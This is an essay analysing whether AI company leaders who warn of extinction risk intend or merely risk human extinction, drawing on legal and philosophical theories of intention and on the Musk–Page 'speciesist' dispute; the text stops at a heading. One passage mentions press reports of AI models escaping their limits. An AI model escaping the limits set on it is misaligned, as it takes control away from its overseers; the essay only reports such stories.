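Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote in his post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic was weeks away from its share offering when Evan Hubinger backed him and put the risk above ten per cent. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. He did still own part of OpenAI, but he had just said publicly that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives too, which was unlikely to raise its price. No one could have counted on the attention he got, either. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since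 2023 without reaching an audience of 100 million.

Hubinger is a harder case because he stayed at Anthropic. Seymour calls his post "officially sanctioned, even approved", and Hubinger did write that "we really do earnestly believe" it. But he gave the estimate as his own, and his colleague Samuel Marks, who joined in, spoke in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

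The best way to tell a gaffe from marketing would be to read the company's internal messages. If Anthropic planned the post, somebody would have discussed it with Hubinger beforehand, or at least approved it. If it was a gaffe, the communications staff would have found out when everyone else did, and their first messages would probably show that they were displeased. It would also help to know whether Hubinger had given similar estimates in years when Anthropic had no shares to sell to the public.

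Without the messages, outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, most of which suggests a gaffe. A good advertisement would have said that AI was terribly dangerous and that Anthropic knew how to control it, but Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He did stress that the risk from current models was low, which would reassure a customer, but that also fits his stated fear of future systems that AI has helped to build.

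Anthropic's behaviour also fits a gaffe. A company running a marketing campaign would have repeated the message, but Anthropic talked about its safeguards and then published a rather mild prospectus. Before Coxon resigned, Gizmodo had relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would list public hostility to AI companies as a key business risk, so Anthropic had little reason to make that hostility worse. American law also limits how companies may promote themselves before selling shares, so Anthropic's lawyers would normally have wanted employees to post less.

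"Gaffe" here means a sincere remark that the speaker's employer would have preferred not to hear in public. There is much stronger evidence that Hubinger meant what he said than that Anthropic planned it, though his sincerity doesn't prove that the chief executive is sincere.

### Sincere belief at a convenient time

Leaders of AI companies could sincerely fear extinction, and have feared it before they entered the business, yet still use warnings of it as marketing. Similarly, a burglar alarm salesman may truly fear burglars because of a break-in at his own house years before he took the job, and still visit more homes in the week after a nearby robbery.

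Several commentators think AI companies' warnings can be sincere and still serve as promotion. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports, in Chinese, on a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, thought that many researchers and executives were probably worried, but that each story about a model escaping its limits also showed off, perhaps unintentionally, how capable the model was. Her colleague Sean O'Kane doubted that the recent incidents were promotion. He thought they looked like the work of companies that didn't fully understand their own models. Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to "hype up their product", even though he thinks they are scared.

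The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. No carmaker would expect to sell trucks that way, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that the warnings are ordinary salesmanship.

Newport, a harsh critic of the companies, later offered a different explanation. He doesn't believe today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, and he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing their most dangerous agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that the companies continue because their leaders believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

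If both belief and self-interest motivate a leader, his opinion should stay much the same while his tone changes with the audience. Altman's record seems roughly to fit this pattern. He gave the same opinion in 2025 as in 2015 but didn't mention it to Congress in between. In his case, as in Anthropic's prospectus, business interests seem to have made the warnings quieter. To show exaggeration, critics would need to find a leader who gives the public a higher estimate of the danger than he gives his friends, and Coxon describes the reverse.

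## What counts as wanting an outcome

Even if the leaders mean their warnings, a critic can still argue that anyone who knowingly risks everybody's death, and could stop, has in some sense chosen it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such cases for centuries, because a person's guilt often depends on whether they meant to cause a death or only knew that they might. Their distinctions help clarify what a critic would have to prove, though they can't show what Altman or Amodei feels.

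### Aims and side effects

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham distinguished two ways a consequence can be intentional. People intend a consequence directly if the prospect of producing it helped move them to act. They intend it obliquely if they foresaw it as likely but acted for some other reason.

Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel hated the king and killed him for the pleasure of it, he intended the death directly, as his ultimate aim. If he wanted to rob the body, he still intended the death directly, but only as a means. If he was shooting at a stag and had no wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit one as the other, he intended the death obliquely.

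A leader who builds AI for the cures it may bring, and thinks it will probably kill everyone, intends our deaths obliquely, like the Tyrrel who shot at the stag. But Bentham's definition requires that the consequence "appeared likely", and people don't ordinarily call one chance in ten likely. By his definition, a leader who puts the chance at ten per cent is risking our lives without intending our deaths, even obliquely. People who would enjoy an event but do nothing to cause it, like Walter, the invented dentist who would welcome our replacement, have only what Bentham called "a bare wish".

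The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, uses a similar distinction to decide what people may do. A footnote in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises the doctrine as permitting an action if the person intends its good effects and doesn't intend its bad effects, either as an end or as a means, and if the good outweighs the bad. A doctor may therefore give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life, but not in order to shorten it.

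Omar, the invented laboratory head who accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits, passes the part of this test that concerns intention. But the doctrine doesn't excuse him unless he can also show that the good outweighs the bad, and a ten per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths.

The hardest cases for the doctrine involve means. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the lever. Fewer approve if the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. The bystander could claim to have intended the collision but not the death, but that is a weak excuse if nobody could survive the collision. A leader who planned to give machines all the world's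 land and energy could likewise claim to have intended only the transfer, not the resulting starvation. He intends to remove humans if his plan needs them out of the way, but not if it would work just as well with everyone alive.

### Four grades of guilt

American criminal law has a more detailed scheme. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Its drafters wanted to replace old terms with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable. Applied to a death, they are roughly as follows:

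- A person kills *purposely* if causing the death is their "conscious object".
- A person kills *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the death.
- A person kills *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it.
- A person kills *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. New Jersey defines recklessness in almost the same words, according to Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022).

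LawShelf, which offers law courses, illustrates the top two grades with a woman whose bomb destroys an airliner with a hundred people on board. She wants to kill two of them, so she kills those two purposely. She has nothing against the other 98, but she knows that the explosion will kill them, so she kills them knowingly. In the Code, "intentionally" means the same as "purposely", so in its terms she didn't intend those 98 deaths. *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, a draft from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, ties purpose even more closely to wanting. Under that draft, a person acts purposely when he or she "consciously desires to cause the result".

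Someone who builds a thing that he thinks has a ten per cent chance of killing everyone acts recklessly if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable and killing people isn't his object. He doesn't act knowingly, because ten per cent is nowhere near practical certainty. If killing people is his object, he acts purposely. Purpose has no minimum probability, so Piet, who chooses designs because they make our deaths more likely, acts purposely even if the chance is tiny.

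A ten per cent chance of killing everyone is surely substantial, but it is harder to settle whether it is unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs an operation that kills one patient in ten isn't reckless if the patient agreed to it and would die without it. A leader could say that his company lowers a risk that its rivals would impose on everyone anyway, or that AI will save more lives than it endangers. Critics answer that the people at risk never agreed to it. The leader isn't even reckless if his argument is good, but if it is bad enough, he probably is, even though it convinced him.

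The grade would change with the leader's beliefs. A leader who privately accepted Torres's argument and was practically certain that posthumans would let ordinary humans die out would be acting knowingly. A leader who had never thought about the danger, although anyone competent in the field should have, would be acting negligently.

The Code also counts a purpose that depends on a condition, unless the condition removes the harm. A burglar who plans to take the jewellery if he finds any intends to steal. By the same reasoning, someone who built AI to replace humanity if the machines proved worthy would already have the purpose of replacing humanity. Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary is different, because genuine consent might remove some or all of the harm.

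### What intentions do

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asked what separates intending an outcome from merely expecting it. He compared two pilots, whom he called Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to break the enemy's morale. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots may drop the same bombs and be equally sure that the children will die.

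Bratman argued that the difference shows up in how they plan. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they are at school and which bombs will reach them. Strategic Bomber never has to solve that problem. If the air force were considering a troop movement that would frighten the enemy into evacuating the school, Terror Bomber would have to oppose it because it would spoil his plan, but Strategic Bomber would have no such reason. If the children moved elsewhere before the raid, Terror Bomber would have to change his target, while Strategic Bomber would still head for the factory.

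A leader who intended human extinction should show similar signs. He would spend time working out how to bring it about, reject plans that made it less likely, and look for a way around any invention that made AI safe. A leader who only foresaw the danger would be delighted by such an invention. But a leader might also oppose a safety rule because it was slow and expensive, which could look the same from outside as opposing it because it would save us. To tell the two motives apart, someone would have to offer him safety measures that took different amounts of time and money, and see whether he still opposed the quick, inexpensive ones.

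### Three leaders and a delay

Three hypothetical people, Agnes, Bruno and Clara, each run an AI company. All three think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 90 per cent chance of a good future with both humans and AI, and a 10 per cent chance of a world with AIs alone. They value the good future at 100 and a world without advanced AI at 20. They disagree only about the world of AIs alone, which Agnes values at minus 500, Bruno at 100 and Clara at 200.

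The value of building to each of them is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For Agnes, this is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

| | Agnes | Bruno | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Build now, with a 10% risk | 40 | 100 | 110 |
| Delay at a cost of 10, then build with a 1% risk | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Delay for free, then build with a 1% risk | 94 | 100 | 101 |

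If the only choice is whether to build, all three build, because each gets more than 20 by building. An outsider would see three people with the same extinction estimate making the same choice, although one dreads extinction and another would prefer it to sharing the future with us.

Now suppose all three are offered a delay that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but takes 10 off each person's total. Agnes accepts, since she would get 84 instead of 40. Bruno and Clara refuse, since he would get 90 instead of 100 and she would get 91 instead of 110. Their refusals look alike, but Bruno simply doesn't want to give up 10 for something he doesn't care about, whereas Clara also dislikes the reduction in risk.

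They respond differently to a free delay. Agnes wants it even more. Bruno gets 100 either way, so he has no reason to choose one over the other. Clara still refuses because 101 is less than 110, and someone would have to pay her 9 to make her indifferent. This is the same test as the free switch offered to the five invented speakers.

For a real company with competitors, any delay has drawbacks. If Agnes waits, she may lose customers, investors and her best researchers, or a rival may get to superintelligence before her. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 6 to her, so a delay that removes nine points is worth 54. If competition means she loses 60 by waiting, delaying would leave her with only 34, which is 6 less than she would get by building at once, so she doesn't wait.

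Competition can also make the delay less useful. If a rival will build anyway, Agnes's delay might reduce the total risk only from 10 per cent to 9. She would gain 6 and lose 10 by waiting, so she refuses again. In a race she may therefore behave exactly like Clara, even though she fears the outcome that Clara likes best. Under an enforceable pause that bound every company, Agnes would give up less for each point of risk removed, so she would accept it. Clara would still object, and would need to find a publicly acceptable reason.

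### The definition in symbols

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base their definition of intention on a similar idea. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had their act made no difference to it.

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of an action *a*, which the table gives for each of the leaders' options. A person performs *a* intentionally if they have at least one alternative and none has a higher expected utility. All three leaders therefore build intentionally when the only alternative is not to build.

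Outcomes need more work. Let *O* be some feature of the world, such as whether humans survive, and let *R* be the alternatives with which we compare *a*. The person intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to a set of features *S* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*b*, *S* ← *S*ₐ), where *b* can be any action in *R*,

and this isn't true of any smaller part of *S*. The arrow means that the features in *S* take the values they would have had under *a*, even though the person does *b* instead. In ordinary words, *S* is what the person is after. If someone handed it to them for nothing, they would have no further reason to do *a*.

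The definition uses a set because people can have two aims at once. In one of the paper's examples, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb where they are having lunch. Although he intends to kill both, he would still plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, because it would still kill Sibella. He would give up the plan only if both deaths were already certain, so both belong to *S*.

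Affecting something is not yet the same as aiming for a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die, even if the operation is dangerous. So the person intends to bring about a result *o* only if they intend to affect *O*, think that *a* could lead to *o*, and find that

EU(*O* ← *o*) ≥ EU(*O* ← *o′*)

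for every other result *o′* that *a* could lead to. That is, they like no other possible result better.

We can apply this to the three leaders by treating the existence of advanced AI and the survival of humanity as separate features, and comparing building with not building. If advanced AI appeared without their help and left everyone alive, not building would be worth 100 to each leader. Building is worth 40 to Agnes and 100 to Bruno, so neither would have a reason to build, which means the existence of AI is all they want from building. Clara would still rather build, because building is worth 110 to her. She would lose interest only if what happens to humans were also fixed (assuming she sees no great value in an empty planet). She therefore intends to affect whether we survive, and because she prefers a world of AIs alone, the definition implies that she intends to bring about our extinction.

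"Intends" sounds too strong when the chance is only 10 per cent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with someone who buys a lottery ticket, and suggest saying that the person "hopes" to win. Clara hopes for our extinction, but she would build AI even if extinction were impossible, since she much prefers the shared future to a world without AI. Bentham would say that two motives act on her at once. Still, she would pick the more dangerous of two otherwise identical designs, as Piet does.

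Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on which alternative we compare their choice with. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Likewise, if we compare building AI now with building it after a delay that has no downside, AI arrives either way, and all Clara gains by refusing to wait is a greater chance that humans die.

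What the definition implies can also change with how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose we describe the future with a single feature that has three possible values: no advanced AI, humans and AI together, and AIs alone. Bruno likes the last two equally, so the definition implies that he intends to bring about both. That is hard to believe, because he doesn't care whether we live or die. The paper acknowledges that intention depends on the choice of model. In the looped trolley case, for example, the bystander intends the man's death if the model treats being hit and dying as the same event, but not if it treats them as separate events. The formal definition makes clear what someone is assuming when they say that a leader intends extinction, but people can still disagree about the assumptions.

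### Michael Druggan's risk worth taking

Michael Druggan, an engineer who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025, has views close to these invented ones. When another user said in an argument on X that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh". TechIssuesToday also reports that he imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as one person. He wrote that it would be very selfish of him to try to stop such an AI from coming into existence, even if the AI put him and those closest to him in danger.

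Druggan denies wanting anyone to die. He has said that nobody in the movement for a "worthy successor" is anti-human and that superintelligence is "worth the risk". He has also written that humans live peacefully beside superintelligence in his ideal future, and that he doesn't see extinction as "an upside in and of itself".

If he means this, he accepts the risk of extinction but doesn't want extinction. Unlike Clara, he likes the shared future best, so he should accept a delay that made it more likely and had no drawbacks. In the Code's terms, his critics would call the risk he defends reckless, but he has no purpose of killing anyone.

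His preference for coexistence would protect us very little, though, if he took his own figure literally. If each human counts as 1 and the superintelligence counts as 10^100, the deaths of all eight billion of us would lower the total by less than one part in 10^90. Someone who reasoned this way could honestly say he would rather we lived, and still refuse the slightest setback to the superintelligence to save us. He would be almost as indifferent as Bruno. But Druggan offered the number as a hypothetical, and people don't always follow their thought experiments that far.

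In July 2025 Druggan announced that he had left xAI "as a result of things I posted" about the philosophy of AI. TechIssuesToday describes this as a dismissal, and PUPUWEB's *Is xAI's Risky Firing Over AI Extinction Views Hurting Trust or Innovation?* gives Musk's comment as "Philosophical disagreements". Musk may have objected to the opinion itself or to one of his engineers publicly calling a parent selfish. Either way, Druggan's posts are poor evidence of what xAI's leadership wanted.

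### Why side effects can look deliberate

Ordinary speech doesn't follow the definitions of Bentham or the Code, as the philosopher Joshua Knobe showed in 2003. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

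Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he foresaw the side effect and didn't care about it.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill. In one version, a sergeant tells him the order will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, the sergeant tells him it will move them out of danger, and it does. In both, the lieutenant says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers and only wants control of the hill. As before, more people called the bad side effect intentional (77 per cent) than the good one (30 per cent).

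Knobe thought that moral judgement is part of our idea of acting intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that people say "intentionally" mainly to express blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. In later experiments, far fewer people said it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment than said he harmed it intentionally, which gives some support to the idea that people separate blame from purpose.

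If people talk about AI in the same way, many will say that a leader who knowingly builds a deadly machine would be killing us intentionally. That would be a normal use of "intentionally", but it wouldn't follow that he wanted us dead. The chairman in Knobe's story didn't want to damage anything, and would have been equally happy with a harmless programme.

The experiments also fit some leaders better than others. The chairman learns the harm will happen and says he doesn't care, which makes him a good model for Bruno. Agnes thinks the harm probably won't happen and would give up a lot to prevent it, so we can't infer from Knobe's percentages what people would say about her.

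### Blame without intention

Some critics may reply that the distinction hardly matters when someone is risking eight billion lives. They have a good argument, though it is about blame:

1. How much we should blame someone for endangering others depends largely on how little weight they give to other people's lives.
2. A person can give those lives very little weight without wanting anyone to die.
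3. Recklessness can therefore deserve as much blame as intentional killing.

Many philosophers and theorists of criminal law accept something like the first premise. Gregory Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* contrasts the Code's four grades of culpability with a view on which blame depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. On that view, someone who pays no attention to a strong reason not to act, such as the danger to everyone on Earth, could be as blameworthy as someone who notices the danger and likes it.

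The Code itself treats some indifferent killers like intentional ones. Its definition of murder includes reckless killings in circumstances that show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Someone who fires a gun into a crowded room for fun can be guilty of murder without wanting to hit anybody. Bruno is extremely indifferent too, since he wouldn't give up anything to keep humanity alive.

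Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define blame separately from intention. A person's degree of blame for an outcome depends on how much less likely they could have made it by acting differently, and is reduced if that would have required a great sacrifice. All three leaders raise the chance of extinction by ten percentage points compared with not building, so each has a blame score of 0.1 before any such reduction, although only Clara intends extinction. Leaders can't lower their scores by refusing to look at the evidence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They argue that we should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

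Their account is less satisfying when several people share the blame. If every fisherman in a village expects the others to overfish, his own restraint wouldn't have saved the fish, so his score is close to zero, even though the village as a whole could have saved them. Likewise, if each AI company is sure that another would build something equally dangerous, each company's score is zero, while together they are responsible for the full 0.1. The authors find this "somewhat disconcerting" and leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members. It suggests that "someone else would have done it" can be true for every leader even if the industry as a whole is to blame.

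There are still reasons to treat intention as worse than recklessness. Someone who wants people dead will try again if they survive, while a reckless person will usually be relieved. A victim may also feel that being targeted is a special kind of wrong. These reasons are weaker when the danger is extinction, since nobody would be left to appreciate the difference. They matter more beforehand, when there is still time to change what a leader does. Agnes would stop if stopping required a small enough sacrifice, but that wouldn't work with Clara.

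## How much words and deeds reveal about motives

Agnes dreads a world with only AIs and Clara would prefer it, but in a race they may run their companies in the same way. Nobody can observe a real chief executive's motives directly, so his critics and defenders have to infer from what he says and does which of the two he resembles. They often stop once they find a quotation that fits their theory, but the quotation is no evidence for that theory if it fits the rival theories just as well.

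### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians compare the theories with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a neighbour's car is in her drive 90% of the time when she is home and 30% of the time when she is out. Seeing the car then favours her being home by a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the car is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 would mean it is evidence that she is out.

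The ratio isn't the probability that she is at home. To work that out, we also need to know how probable it was before we looked, expressed as odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If she is at home half the time, the odds that she is in rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. If she works abroad and is at home only one day in twenty, they rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 per cent. The car is equally good evidence in both cases, but in the second she is still probably out.

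The claim about AI leaders can be false in several ways. A leader who doesn't want machines to succeed humanity may be terrified of human extinction, may think it's a fairy tale that helps raise money, or may hardly think about it. A critic has to consider how probable the evidence would be in each case.

### From cheap talk to costly acts

Acts that require a sacrifice are usually the best evidence of a motive, followed by statements against the speaker's interest, private documents, secondhand reports and, last, public statements that are easy to make. But a clear sentence in a diary can be better evidence than a sacrifice that a dozen people agreed to for different reasons.

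Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and if others can't easily check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't advises the listener on a decision. If both want the same result, the listener can rely on the advice. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer any believable advice has to be, and beyond a certain point the listener does best to ignore the speaker.

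A chief executive's statement that he wants humanity to flourish is weak evidence about his motives. If 99 per cent of leaders who want humans to stay in charge would say this, and 95 per cent of those who secretly hope for our replacement would too, then the secret hope makes the statement 0.96 times as likely. Someone who had put the probability of the secret hope at 5 per cent would lower it to 4.8 per cent. The statement is probably true of most people who make it, but it barely helps us find the exceptions.

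Secondhand reports of what a leader said off guard can be better evidence than this, but they can also mislead. American courts exclude most hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, because the original speaker wasn't under oath and can't be cross-examined in front of the jury. He may have been joking, and the person repeating his words may have misheard them, misremembered them or made them up.

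Even a low rate of these errors can weaken the evidence a lot. Suppose a leader who wants succession has a 50 per cent chance of admitting it to a friend, and a leader who doesn't want it has a 5 per cent chance of saying the same thing to be provocative. If we heard the remark ourselves, it would be 10 times as likely to come from a leader who wants succession as from one who doesn't. But suppose we hear of it only from the friend, who passes on a real remark 90 per cent of the time and, when there was no remark, reports one anyway 5 per cent of the time. The ratio then falls to about 5. If the friend's rate of false reports is 20 per cent, it falls to 2.3. False reports have this effect because most leaders who don't want succession never make such a remark, which leaves many opportunities for a friend to report one falsely.

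Private documents avoid some of these problems because they preserve the writer's exact words, and he had no public audience to impress. The Federal Rules of Evidence let a court hear a person's statement about his own plan or motive at the time he made it, even though it is hearsay. He knew his own mind best and had no time to forget, but he could still have been lying. The writer of an email may want to please its reader, as Altman did when he wrote to Musk in 2015, so a diary is usually better evidence. Somebody also chooses which documents the public sees.

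The same rules make an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker isn't available to testify, a court may hear a statement so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. Michael Druggan left xAI over his posts about superintelligence, so we can be fairly sure that he meant them. A serving chief executive who said he would be content to see machines replace us would alarm his customers, staff and several governments, so few would say it without meaning it.

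However, whether a statement is damaging depends on the audience. The same sentence might win applause at one of Daniel Faggella's symposia. A company's warning that its own products could kill everyone also looks like a statement against interest, but according to the marketing theory it isn't one.

Deeds have the advantage that people usually have to give something up to do them. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an employer could learn about a student's ability from a degree, even if the student had been taught nothing useful. Suppose a degree raises lifetime earnings by 100, and the effort of getting it is equivalent to losing 60 for an able student and 130 for a less able one. Only the able student enrols, so the employer can identify her by her degree. If the effort were equivalent to losing 60 for both of them, both would enrol and the employer would learn nothing. Raising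 the figure to 90 for both would make the degree harder to get but no more informative.

So how much someone sacrifices to do something reveals less about their motive than whether a person with a different motive would have done the same. A company might spend a billion dollars on making its models follow instructions because its chief executive fears human extinction, or because customers want models that do what they ask.

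### Musk's story about Larry Page

The most famous evidence that the head of a leading AI company was content for machines to replace humanity is a secondhand report about Larry Page. He was Google's chief executive in 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind. If the report is accurate, Page held much the same view as Richard Sutton and had far more power to act on it.

On 28 April 2026 Musk was the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury in Oakland that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Musk said that was insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". The Ringer (2026), whose reporter was in court, sets the conversation at Page's home. The reporter thought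 Musk told the story so confusingly that she might not have followed it if she hadn't already known it.

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. They argued about AI there late at night, perhaps with no one else in the room. They also argued about it at a party, where other people could hear.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates that argument to Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. *The control key* (2023), a Time article that tells the same story, reports Musk's warning that AI might make our species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness. He thought it would just be the next stage of evolution, and that a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious human.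 Musk answered that he was pro-human.

The physicist Max Tegmark was also at the party, but remembers it as taking place on 18 July 2015. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a long debate by a pool in the Napa Valley, which began after cocktails and drew a growing circle of listeners. Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. He said the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He worried that fear of AI would delay this or cause the military to take over the technology. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist".

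*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), supports the later date. It places the quarrel at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, in July 2015. More than 30 guests were there, and some moved closer to listen. In this account, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if so, the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue his utopia anyway.

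The reporters spoke to two people who had been at the party. One of them could have been Tegmark, so it would be unsafe to count them as two more witnesses.

#### What the witnesses agree on

Page almost certainly used the insult. Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that "there were witnesses" to it, according to Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* (2023), and Tegmark had described it in print six years earlier.

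The remark about extinction is much less certain, because only Musk reports it. In the passage from the Carlson interview that Futurism quotes, Musk says he asked how they would make sure humanity was "okay", and Page called him a speciesist. Musk's 2017 account was milder still. He told Vanity Fair that some of his conversations with Page had become "quite heated". He added that "it's not just Larry", because many futurists were fatalistic about robots and expected humans to have "some sort of peripheral role", which implies that humans would survive (reproduced in a blog post by pbokelly, 2017).

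Tegmark describes Page as optimistic that night. Expecting a good outcome is different from being content with a bad one, but it is unclear whether the outcome Page expected included humans. If he thought that good lives for digital minds could make up for the loss of human ones, he might have called the future good and human extinction fine in the same conversation.

Musk's version could be accurate even though nobody else confirms it. If Page made the remark at home, the guests in Napa could not have heard it. If he made it at the party, they could still have missed it, because Page has a vocal cord condition and, according to Metz and colleagues, spoke in a whisper. But Musk could also have misheard a whisper, and after telling the story for years, he may remember Page's position as simpler and more shocking than it was. The confusion over 2013 and 2015 suggests that somebody is remembering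 several arguments as one.

#### What the witnesses stood to gain

Musk had a lot to gain from the story. He was asking for more than $150 billion in damages (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* gives the figure as up to $134 billion, and adds that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He needed the jury to believe that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity, as a charity that would be the opposite of Google. The story of a Google boss who shrugged at extinction helped him make that case. Musk also owned a competitor of both companies, and was already promoting his own chatbot when he spoke to Carlson in 2023.

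On the other hand, he was under oath, apparently for the first time when telling this story. The insult alone would have been enough to explain his fear of Google, so he didn't need to invent the rest. But an oath is a weaker safeguard when the conversation was private, because only Page could easily show that the account was false.

Courts rely on cross-examination to expose bad testimony, but OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had little reason to use it on this remark. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he didn't challenge Musk's fears about AI and instead argued that Musk was at least as interested in profit as anyone at OpenAI. Savitt did ask whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety, a question that would have been useful to ask about Page too.

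Musk told the story to explain why he had started OpenAI. That explanation depended only on whether he had heard the remark and taken it seriously, so the court did not need to decide what Page believed.

Tegmark is a better witness in some ways. He published his account nine years before the trial, and he writes warmly about Page, with whom he had dinner that evening. But he isn't independent of Musk. According to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, Musk was his friend and an adviser to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Musk also donated $10 million to the institute.

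#### How it ended

The trial didn't settle what Page had said. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune (2026) points out. The judge had already told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, according to DW.

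Page doesn't seem to have replied. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, published after Musk's first day in court, reports that Page hadn't commented. His silence is only weak evidence that the story is true, because a billionaire who avoids publicity might well ignore a false story, and any lawyer would advise him to stay out of someone else's lawsuit. If we guess that he would keep quiet nine times out of ten if the story were true and seven times out of ten if it were false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3.

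The end of Page's friendship with Musk also reveals little about what Page thought of human extinction. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. Losing a star researcher to a friend would be enough to explain his silence.

### From a story to a probability

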